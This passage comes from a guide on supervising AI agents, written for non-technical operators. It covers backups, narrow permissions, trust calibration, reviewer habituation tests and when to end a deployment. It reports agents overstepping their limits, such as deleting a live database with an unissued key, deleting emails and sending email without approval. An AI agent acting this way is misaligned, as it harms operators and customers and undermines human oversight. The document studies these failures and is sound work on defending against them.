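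Some spending controls react too late. InfoQ (2026) warns that budget controls on Amazon's cloud work at invoice time, whereas alerts on particular actions work when the agent takes them. It recommends running each agent in a separate account, where the company can block expensive services without affecting anything else. Even a control called a cap may not stop the spending. Jowi Morales reported in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap received an $18,000 bill. An attacker had run up the charges using an exposed key, but an agent in a loop could overrun a cap in the same way. Operators should check whether a limit blocks the next purchase or only reports it. A prepaid balance that doesn't refill automatically is a simple alternative.

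### Preparing for losses that take seconds

A person watching the agent would almost certainly not have saved PocketOS's database. The deletion took nine seconds, and participants in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds on average to decide on one plainly worded prompt. In about the same time, the person would have had to understand a technical command, realise that it affected the live system and stop the program.

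A recent backup greatly reduces the work that follows such a deletion, though it doesn't prevent one. In an invented example, a firm that takes 20 bookings a day and needs ten minutes to reconstruct each lost one would face 200 minutes of work for each day since its last backup.

| Age of the latest usable backup | Bookings to reconstruct | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day, the average with nightly backups | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
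| One week | 140 | 23 hours |
| Three months | 1,800 | 300 hours |

The agent must not be able to delete the backup along with the original. The safest arrangement is to keep a copy with another company under a separate login, which also protects against the hosting provider's mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it hadn't had a backup elsewhere, although no AI agent was involved. Operators should also do one practice restore to find out whether the backup works and how long restoring it takes.

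A key with narrow permissions can prevent the loss altogether. If the key in PocketOS's files had worked only in the staging environment, Railway would have refused to delete the live volume. The PocketOS agent used a key that nobody had given it, so before an agent starts work on a computer, somebody should also remove any broader keys stored there or move them out of its reach. InfoQ also recommends short-lived keys, so that one left in a forgotten file soon stops working.

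## Supervision by operators without technical training

Technical training doesn't by itself make people careful supervisors. Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and many of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed skim their prompts. Training does help people investigate. A suspicious developer can open the script, search the log or ask a colleague, while an equally suspicious operator without training may be unable to find out what the agent did.

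### What changes when the operator can't read the record

Permission prompts are harder to judge because, as Yan points out, the technical names of an agent's tools don't show consequences such as spending, publishing or deleting. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools into plain categories based on their descriptions, but in a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so the miss rate may be lower in ordinary use.

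Plain wording helps operators understand what an action will do, but not whether the task requires it. All the prompts in Yan's experiment were in plain language, yet 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. Neither action was part of the task. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

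Operators without technical training also find it harder to state limits. Someone who asks an agent to sort out an inbox probably thinks of moving messages into folders. They may not know that the agent's access to the account could let it change the forwarding rules or edit the address book, so they don't think to forbid either.

An operator who can't read a log often learns of a mistake from its effects, and other people may notice first. For example, a customer may ask why she received two invoices, or a supplier may complain that nobody replied. Wang and colleagues' classification of incidents includes cases where users regain control only after the consequential actions have begun or finished. They also note that failures with wider effects are harder for the people affected to repair.

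Finally, an operator without technical training may have nobody who can take over. In a software company, another engineer can stop an agent and read its log, but in a one-person business, nobody else may know which accounts the agent uses, and hiring a technician takes time and money. In the formula for the net saving per task, these problems tend to lower d, the chance of catching an unauthorised action in time, and to raise the repair times C and L.

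### Expertise in the task and expertise in the agent

Expertise in the task mainly helps people recognise wrong outputs, while expertise in the agent helps them find out what it did along the way. A bookkeeper can see that an invoice charges the wrong tax rate, but may not discover that the agent changed the tax setting for all future invoices. A programmer could find that change in the log without realising that the rate is wrong.

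A biologist who uses an agent to analyse an experiment may be in the bookkeeper's position. *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They observed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, carried out ordinary laboratory tasks. The team ran the agents on repeatable tasks and then examined the outputs and logs. The field notes cited in the report date from October to December 2025.

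Between them, these researchers had both kinds of expertise, and examining the agents' work was their job. Someone who runs an agent alongside other work would probably have greater difficulty than they did.

One task used recordings of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team traced the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". To find the problem, the team had to know why each fly should count separately and be able to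 reconstruct what the agent had done.

An operator who knows the task well can check some of the agent's work quickly without using code. For another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

But some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

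The team also debated how much to tell the agent. A short prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added intermediate steps and other help. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt, but the run was more expensive. Long prompts are also difficult for non-experts to write, because the operator has to know the steps in advance.

Reading the full record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute.

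The fieldwork covers one laboratory and doesn't count how often such failures occurred, so it can't show how common they are.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The last column of the table lists ways an operator who can't read logs might partly meet each condition.

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | A partial substitute |
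|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of what the agent can do, where it fails and how to control it | A plain list of everything each connected account allows |
| Observation | A view of the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output | The sent folder, the invoice list and the bank statement |
| Control | The ability to limit tools and data, require confirmation and forbid actions | Permissions set in the account instead of in the instruction |
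| Timely intervention | The ability to pause, redirect, undo or shut down before errors compound | A practised way to disconnect the agent |

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the systems they observed emphasized intervention most, and sometimes control. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

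Meeting only some of the conditions isn't enough, even for technical people. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting emails but could not stop it from her phone.

### Business users who missed flaws despite warnings

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who knew the task but had no professional experience in programming or data science. They worked in marketing, sales or business development. Across this survey and a later one, 18 of 26 respondents said they used tools like ChatGPT daily or weekly to analyse data.

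A language model wrote and ran code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company. For each of eight tasks, participants read a plain-language account of the model's methods and results and listed any shortcomings. To encourage care, Virk and Liu warned participants with every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them first restate its methods in their own words, and paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

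Participants still didn't detect any flaw consistently, and some flaws that could lead to bad business decisions were missed by all ten. Noticing many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, which five of the ten noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this even though seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. They noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions.

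A second survey of 18 people tested two changes to the presentation. Eight of nine participants noticed the pricing flaw when the explanation set out the AI's steps clearly, but only four of nine did when it also offered two alternatives to each step. But on four other tasks, the people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. With nine people in each group, these results don't settle which format is better.

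Virk and Liu had no comparison group of data analysts, so the study can't show how much technical training would have helped. The model they used, Llama 3.1 70B, is now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers made sure that each explanation matched the code. An agent's own account may not match its code and might omit an unauthorised action, and participants were already poor at noticing what was missing.

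### Who should carry the burden

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that oversight should be a joint effort but currently falls almost entirely on users. Interfaces display reminders to double-check for mistakes but don't give people a practical way to do it. Passi and Singh agree, and warn that users become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for failures that others shaped. The two works aren't independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote both. He also co-wrote *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

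They argue for shifting the burden to builders because builders decide whether an agent leaves a readable record, which permissions exist and what happens by default. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and to give novices simple summaries and alerts. The position paper proposes deliberate pauses, such as asking users to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.

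Both works also assign duties to deployers, the organisations that use agents in their work. Passi and Singh say deployers should give supervisors time, training and authority, and should insist on access to the relevant logs after an incident. The position paper recommends rotating supervisors, sharing long tasks between several people and having each output approved by someone who does not benefit from it.

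The owner of a one-person business is the user, the deployer and the beneficiary at once, so these duties reduce the owner's burden only when they fall on the builder. Such an owner also has little chance of negotiating access to a large supplier's records.

One argument for leaving more responsibility with operators is that they choose what access to grant. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time. Passi and Singh criticise this for presenting the user as the responsible party. But an agent's builder can't know that a particular folder holds the only copy of a client's contract. Michael and Roesner point out that a single policy for all of a product's users can't meet their different needs.

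Operators can make sensible decisions about an agent's access only if the options are clear. Jer Crane, who runs the software company PocketOS, says he misunderstood what one key could do. A shop owner is unlikely to understand a list of mailbox permissions any better.

The other main argument is that added checks make agents less useful. Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. The position paper acknowledges early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. It also concedes that monitoring how carefully employees review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and calls for further research to evaluate such measures.

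The position paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference is important, but it doesn't show that people can't improve. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, though they all had some programming knowledge.

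The argument about usefulness is weakest against safeguards that work without anyone's attention. Railway's 48-hour delay before permanent deletion requires nothing from customers until something goes wrong, and a trash folder that the agent can't empty would work the same way. There is good reason to make builders responsible for safe defaults, since they can add such a safeguard once for every customer and non-expert operators usually can't add it themselves. Operators still have to decide which accounts to connect. Until the defaults improve, that decision is their best protection because it doesn't depend on reading the agent's commands.

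### A set-up for a one-person business

Suppose a self-employed piano tuner wants an agent to answer customers' emails and prepare invoices, about 30 messages a week in total. The table shows one cautious way to start. All the times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Estimated set-up (minutes) | Estimated time per week (minutes) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | 40 | 0 | Forwarded mail still exposes customers' details to the agent and may contain malicious instructions |
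| Read-only start, for two weeks | 10 | 15, during those weeks only | The agent may pass on what it reads if it can also use the web |
| Drafts only | 10 | 30 | The tuner may send a draft with a wrong amount or recipient |
| Spending cap | 10 | 0 | The agent can waste everything below the cap, and a cap doesn't prevent undercharging |
| Tested backup | 60 | 5 | Changes since the last copy are lost, and a backup can't undo a disclosure |
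| Fixed weekly check | 10 | 20 | A problem can continue for a week, and a quick check may miss a rare one |

The separate account consists of a new mailbox, to which the tuner forwards customers' messages, and a separate login for the invoicing software. The agent never receives the tuner's password. If it runs on the tuner's computer, it also needs its own user account there, without access to personal files or saved passwords. The 40 minutes include time to practise using a phone to disconnect the agent.

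During the read-only weeks, the agent lists the replies and invoices it would have prepared, and the tuner compares them with the ones actually sent. The trial should use the normal volume of mail, because Yue's agent had managed a small test inbox well.

After that, the agent may write drafts, but only the tuner sends them. If the mail service can't allow drafting without also allowing sending, the agent can write drafts in a shared document for the tuner to copy. Both arrangements give the tuner control over sending email, which the 20 students studied in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) wanted to approve more than any of four other tasks. The estimate allows one minute per draft, enough to check the recipient, the amount and the bank details.

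A prepaid balance can cap the agent's running costs. The agent needs no access to a bank account or payment card, because customers pay the tuner directly. The backup should contain both the mail and the invoices, under a login the agent doesn't have. Most of the 60 minutes allotted to the backup are for restoring a few items to make sure the copy works.

The weekly check relies on the tuner's knowledge of the business. The tuner looks for an invoice for each visit in the appointment diary, then for any invoice without a visit. People tend to overlook omissions, and starting with the diary makes a missing invoice obvious. The tuner then checks the sent folder, the trash, the forwarding rules and the remaining prepaid balance. Doing this at the same time every week makes it harder to put off.

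By these estimates, the set-up and the read-only trial take 170 minutes, and supervision takes 55 minutes a week after that. If each message takes four minutes by hand, the tuner would otherwise spend 120 minutes a week on them. The agent therefore saves 65 minutes a week once it starts writing drafts, and the tuner recovers the initial time during the fifth week. These figures leave out time spent correcting drafts or repairing damage.

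A smaller business may save no time, because the backup and the weekly check take 25 minutes regardless of the number of messages. With eight messages a week, the tuner would spend 33 minutes supervising the agent to avoid 32 minutes of work.

If the tuner is ill or away, drafts stay unsent until the tuner returns, so nobody has to take over the approvals. The tuner can also leave an accountant or relative a one-page note on how to disconnect the agent if something goes wrong while the tuner can't be reached.

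## How supervision changes trust in an agent

Operators use what they learn from each check of an agent's work to decide how closely to supervise the next run. Operators who trust an agent too much miss unauthorised actions, and those who trust it too little spend time on checks that find nothing.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on a given task. Over-trust means relying on the agent more than its reliability justifies, and under-trust means relying on it less than that. Both ideas come from research on older kinds of automation. In "Humans and Automation" (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". In "Trust in Automation" (2004), John Lee and Katrina See linked trust to what people believe about a system's performance, how it works and what it is for.

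A person who stops checking an agent isn't necessarily over-trusting it, because the agent may have performed well enough to justify less checking. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, point out that judging whether trust is well calibrated requires knowing both how much someone relied on the agent and whether its performance justified that reliance. Most studies of trust in agents measure only reliance.

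Trust can also be right for one task and wrong for another. Summer Yue's trust in her agent, for instance, may have suited her small test inbox but was too high for her real one.

### How clean runs reduce checking

Operators tend to check less after a series of clean runs. This is reasonable if the runs really were clean, but an operator who checks less also finds fewer problems, which makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

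Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in five of every 100 runs (the figures here are invented). An operator who checks carefully finds three of the five. After a few quiet weeks, the operator starts to skim and finds only one. In the operator's records, the agent now appears three times as reliable, although only the checking has changed. This apparent improvement then seems to justify checking even less.

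Operators can avoid this by checking a fixed number of randomly chosen runs each month with the same care and comparing only those runs over time.

### Why an overstep may matter more than an error

An agent's ordinary mistakes and its unauthorised actions give an operator different reasons to doubt it. Pochampally and colleagues explain the difference with a 1995 model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. For an agent, ability corresponds to the quality of its output, and integrity to staying within the limits of its authority.

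An operator could lose more trust in an agent that exceeds its instructions once than in one that makes several ordinary errors. A wrong date on an invoice gives the operator a reason to check dates. But if the agent sends an invoice it was told only to draft, the operator has reason to doubt every limit that exists only as an instruction, including limits on payments and deletions.

The AuthorizationBench results give mixed support for broadly distrusting an agent after a harmless overstep. Such an overstep is some evidence that the agent will overstep harmfully, but agents tended to overstep repeatedly on particular tasks, so it is weaker evidence about unrelated ones. An operator has good reason to tighten the limits on the task where it happened and on similar actions elsewhere, but less reason to distrust everything the agent does.

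### Delegation regret among students

Pochampally and colleagues introduced the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent for acting beyond its authority, even if it did the work well. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. Each session lasted about 45 minutes. The files were invented, and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky.

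| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least when it sent the email, and their wish to approve its actions was by far the strongest for that task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. But their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed and how much they wanted to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks. They seem to have wanted to approve the email once before it went out rather than watch the agent more closely throughout.

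High stakes alone did not have this effect. The assignment task had the highest stakes because a student could submit the wrong file. But the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting, whereas nobody could take back the email.

Students who felt regret often still thought well of the agent's work. One thought it risky to let the agent send an email without a second look, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". On the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

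Delegation regret differs from what aviation researchers call automation surprise, in which the autopilot's actions confuse pilots. The students understood that the agent had sent the email, so a clearer explanation afterwards would not have helped. Wanting to approve emails also doesn't necessarily mean that an operator under-trusts the agent, because the operator may expect a good draft and still want the final say.

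People sometimes felt this regret even when the agent had followed instructions. The task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused for a review. People may discover some of their limits only when they see an agent cross them. This is another reason to let an agent only prepare drafts at first, as in the piano tuner's set-up.

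Other factors may also have affected the ratings. The students rated the email task as the least successful of the five, so weaker output may explain part of the drop in trust. They were asked to name the riskiest aspect of each task, which encouraged complaints. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The version of OpenClaw they used sent emails without showing them to the students first, so the result is partly a reaction to that design.

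The sample was small, and the students knew computing but had little experience with agents. Twelve had tried tools that act for the user, most of them only a few times, and none had used OpenClaw. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious. That is plausible, but in Yan's experiment the people without software backgrounds approved many actions that went beyond the task.

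Because the tasks came in a fixed order, the ratings give some indication of whether the loss of trust carried over to the next task. Average trust fell from 3.90 on the first task to 3.10 on the email, then rose to 3.95 on the next task. The unreviewed email did not noticeably lower trust in the agent's later work, which counts against the idea that one overstep makes people doubt an agent in general. The loss of trust might have lasted longer if the email had reached a real professor, or if the next task had required more than a recommendation.

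Pochampally and colleagues describe the students' trust as calibrated to each task. They found that trust varied between tasks, but they did not measure how reliable the agent was on each one. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. It tested OpenClaw in simulated situations designed to prompt it to do something the user hadn't agreed to, such as emailing a draft when the user had only wondered what a colleague would think of it. OpenClaw did so in 46 of 174 runs. Wajo, the company behind the test, makes a competing assistant, and ordinary requests are less likely to prompt such mistakes. Even so, a failure rate of about a quarter in these situations suggests that the students were right to want approval before an email went out.

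### What OpenClaw users wrote on Reddit

Ma and colleagues studied a much larger group of OpenClaw users through Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and analysed 73,093 of them. They also used the model to label each account with something the writer cared about, such as independence, reliability or low cost, and whether the writer's experience had supported it ("met") or undermined it. Of these accounts, 44,767 also described a consequence for the writer.

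| Consequence described | Posts | Share in which the writer's value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Starting, continuing or stopping use | 4,973 | 56.3% |
| Money and computing resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Ma and colleagues sorted the values into six groups, and posts about supervision were mostly negative in every group. The share of values met ranged from 46.9% in posts about pursuing one's own goals to 10.3% in posts about who can use the agent. The researchers conclude that supervision is a burden inherent in delegation, whatever the user values.

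The low figures are partly a result of how the researchers defined the categories. They defined risk exposure as harm that a post reported or clearly expected, so a value could seldom be met in that category. People are probably also less likely to write a post when supervision is easy. The figures are therefore better evidence of what users complain about than of how burdensome supervision usually is.

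The users accepted oversight itself. In posts about approval gates and other points where a person could step in, the value was met 67.7% of the time. Users were content with limits they had set before a run and records they could read afterwards, and one was happy with a single rule that nothing went out without a person. They complained about requests that arrived during a run, either for steps they had already allowed or on a screen nobody was watching. One user took the repeated requests to mean that they had set up the agent wrongly. Unnecessary prompts can therefore make people less confident in their own set-up, and perhaps push them towards approving everything automatically.

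The analysis shows little about trust. The published percentages imply that about 700 posts described an effect on how much the writer relied on the agent, and that the writer's value was met in roughly a third of them. Ma and colleagues draw no conclusions from these posts because a post doesn't show how well the agent performed.

The analysis also gives no rate of abandonment, because a single category covers people who kept using an agent, planned to start, switched to another tool or quit. The researchers also read 20 excerpts about starting, continuing or stopping use, taken from posts about reliability, and report that people rarely stopped using the agent because of repeated failure. Instead, they changed the underlying model, moved the agent to another host or asked less of it. This suggests that ordinary errors lead people to trust an agent with less rather than stop trusting it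 altogether. But people who gave up an agent may also have stopped posting about it, so the finding probably understates how many quit.

Other users gave their agents more freedom when nothing had gone wrong. One was arranging to give the agent a phone number and access to a debit card. Extending an agent's access this way goes beyond the evidence from earlier runs, because handling messages well does not show how an agent will handle money.

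All the percentages are shares of posts, so a few prolific writers could count many times. The writers were early adopters describing the agent's first months of public use. Human coders who checked 400 posts agreed with 96% of the model's labels for consequences, but they saw those labels before deciding for themselves. The labels are also less certain for rare categories, which include supervision, risk and trust.

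### How experienced users supervise

Usage logs record what people did, which avoids some of the problems with posts and ratings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks for permission. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

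More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent later. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents that can work for long periods.

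The two main rival explanations are habituation, in which people turn on auto-approval because they are tired of prompts and no longer expect trouble, and selection, in which the experienced users are different people from the average beginner.

Selection probably accounts for part of the change. The figures for auto-approval and interruptions cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily are likely to be more comfortable with it from the start, and people who distrusted it may have stopped using it before then. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so users could only move toward more auto-approval from where they started.

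The switch to auto-approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. If the share of auto-approved sessions rose from 20% to 40%, all sessions had the same number of turns, and the interruption rate within each type of session stayed constant, the overall rate could rise from 5% to 9% only if people interrupted 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. A gap that wide seems implausible, so something else probably changed too, such as the difficulty of the work or how closely people watched it.

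### Whether more interruptions mean better supervision

Claude classified the reasons people gave for interrupting in 500,000 interruptions, and they mostly concerned the work itself. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%). An agent exceeding its permissions is not among these common reasons, though some of the corrections may have involved it. The rise in interruptions therefore suggests that experienced users still follow the work, but it doesn't show that they would notice an unauthorised action.

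Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but in 45.7% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Most correction therefore happened after the agent had stopped. That is often soon enough for code that nobody has used yet, but it would be too late for an email the agent had sent or a payment it had made.

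Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This isn't alarming by itself, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and most probably contain nothing worth stopping.

The habituation explanation fits the signs of approval fatigue among Anthropic's testers and the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have better instincts for when to step in, but in *Looks Fine to Me*, experience with agents didn't measurably help people fix silent defects.

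Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote nearly all the final code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing. The researchers note that the agent's work may have been better suited to the task, in which case the developers' trust was well placed, or that the developers may have looked at it less closely. An automated scanner also found about 3.2 times as many new security flaws per line in code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. This makes less scrutiny the more likely explanation, although the two kinds of session may have involved different projects.

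The best evidence for Anthropic's view comes from its own staff, and includes at least some information about both reliance and performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a completed task can still contain an unauthorised action.

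The evidence suggests that experienced users stay involved but have largely stopped checking individual actions. This may be a sensible use of their time when the agent writes code that they can test and discard. Anthropic acknowledges that the same shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. For actions that can't be undone, an operator who supervises this way would need another safeguard, such as a limit on what the agent can send or spend.

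### Testing whether a person is still checking

Approval and interruption rates can't show whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the reviewers directly. If approval is a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the organisation's policy states. Useful evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews.

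The most direct method the paper describes is habituation testing, which resembles Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. The organisation occasionally gives the reviewer a plainly wrong proposal, and the software blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it.

At the imaginary firm whose agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices, a manager could test the clerk by adding a draft with the wrong bank details to the clerk's queue every few weeks, with sending disabled for that draft. If the clerk catches nine out of ten, the true detection rate could still be between about 55% and nearly 100%, so the test can reveal a serious lapse but not a gradual decline. The manager should vary the mistakes, since a clerk who learns to look for bank details may overlook a wrong recipient. The manager should also tell the clerk that such tests happen, because unannounced ones could damage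 trust between them.

A person who works alone can't easily set themselves a surprise test. The self-employed piano tuner could ask an accountant or relative to add a false invoice to the drafts now and then, as long as nobody can send it by accident. Otherwise, the tuner can time the weekly check. If it used to take 20 minutes and now takes five, and the number of messages hasn't fallen, the tuner is probably looking less carefully.

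## Deciding to continue, restrict or end a deployment

Checking an agent, and checking the people who review it, is worthwhile only if the operator acts on the results. An operator who is unhappy with an agent has several options short of switching it off, and most of them preserve some of the time the agent saves.

### Five responses, from lightest to heaviest

| Response | What changes | Main weakness |
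|---|---|---|
| More checking | A person reads more of the agent's work, or reads it more closely | It takes time on every run, and attention fades |
| Narrower permissions | The agent loses an account, a folder or a kind of action | The operator has to know which access caused the trouble |
| Drafts only | The agent prepares messages or changes, and a person carries them out | The person may send drafts unread |
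| Suspension | The agent stops, but its set-up stays in place | Work piles up, and its keys may still be valid |
| Termination | The deployment ends, and the operator withdraws all access | The operator loses the saving |

More checking works best against wrong outputs that a person can recognise. It would have done little for PocketOS, which needed a narrower key.

Restrictions make failures easier to deal with but don't rule out any kind of failure. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and every kind occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked mostly alone. When agents worked more independently, the incidents included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions nobody could undo. An operator who restricts an agent to writing drafts should therefore expect mistakes to continue but be easier to catch.

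Suspending an agent gives the operator time to investigate, but restarting it unchanged may bring the problem back. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, an AI model judged that returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments. The operator should clear any half-finished work before the agent resumes.

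### A procedure for deciding

1. Before the deployment starts, write down which events will lead to which response, and name the person who decides.
2. Log every incident and the minutes spent on supervision and repairs.
3. Hold a review on a set date, even if nothing seems wrong.
4. At the review, compare the options, including ending the deployment.
5. Carry out the decision. If it is termination, withdraw the agent's access and check that it is gone.

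The imaginary firm whose agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices might choose these triggers, with invented thresholds:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent sends anyone's bank details without approval | Suspend it the same day |
| It takes any other unauthorised action, even a harmless one | Remove the permission it used until the review |
| Supervision averages more than 12 minutes a task for a month | Bring the review forward |
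| The provider changes the underlying model | Return to drafts only for 50 tasks |
| Nobody uses the agent for 30 days | Withdraw its access |

Operators who set triggers in advance find it harder to excuse an incident on the grounds that the agent has been useful. A change of model should be one of the triggers, because even a better model can disrupt a working set-up. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

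The incident log will be incomplete. If people catch 60% of unauthorised actions and the log has three entries, about five probably occurred. At the review, the firm should divide the number of entries by its estimated detection rate before calculating p, the chance that a run contains an unauthorised action.

The firm should also separate set-up time from recurring supervision. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper on agents for materials research, makes this distinction because mixing the two exaggerates the work of keeping an agent running. The firm shouldn't count past set-up time against continuing, because ending the deployment won't recover it, but it should count any new set-up that a restriction would require. Some "one-time" work has to be repeated whenever a model or an account changes.

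Only 39% of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed had been compared with existing software or human work. The firm needs to measure its own baseline before the agent takes over, because people may no longer be doing the work by hand when the deployment is reviewed.

To end the deployment, the firm has to cancel scheduled tasks, revoke the agent's keys in each connected service, change any passwords it shared with the agent and remove the agent's payment card. It should also delete forwarding rules and shared links the agent created, because these can keep working after its account is deleted. Somebody can then check that the service refuses an old key, and look for new sign-ins a week later. The firm should keep the logs in case a problem appears later.

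### Comparing the options

The earlier supervision-time example can show how the options compare. As before, a task takes M = 30 minutes by hand, p = 0.05, and a correction takes C = 45 minutes. S is the supervision time per task, d is the chance of catching an unauthorised action in time, and L is the number of minutes lost when one is missed.

If the agent can only write drafts, a person spends six minutes finishing and sending each one, so the agent replaces only 24 minutes of work. The example also assumes that a missed action can then result in at most 60 minutes of lost time, because the agent can't send anything itself. All values are invented.

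| Option | M | S | d | Net minutes saved per task, L = 300 | Net minutes saved per task, L = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 30 | 6 | 0.6 | 16.65 | −37.35 |
| More checking | 30 | 12 | 0.9 | 14.48 | 0.98 |
| Drafts only (L capped at 60) | 24 | 6 | 0.6 | 15.45 | 15.45 |
| End the deployment | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

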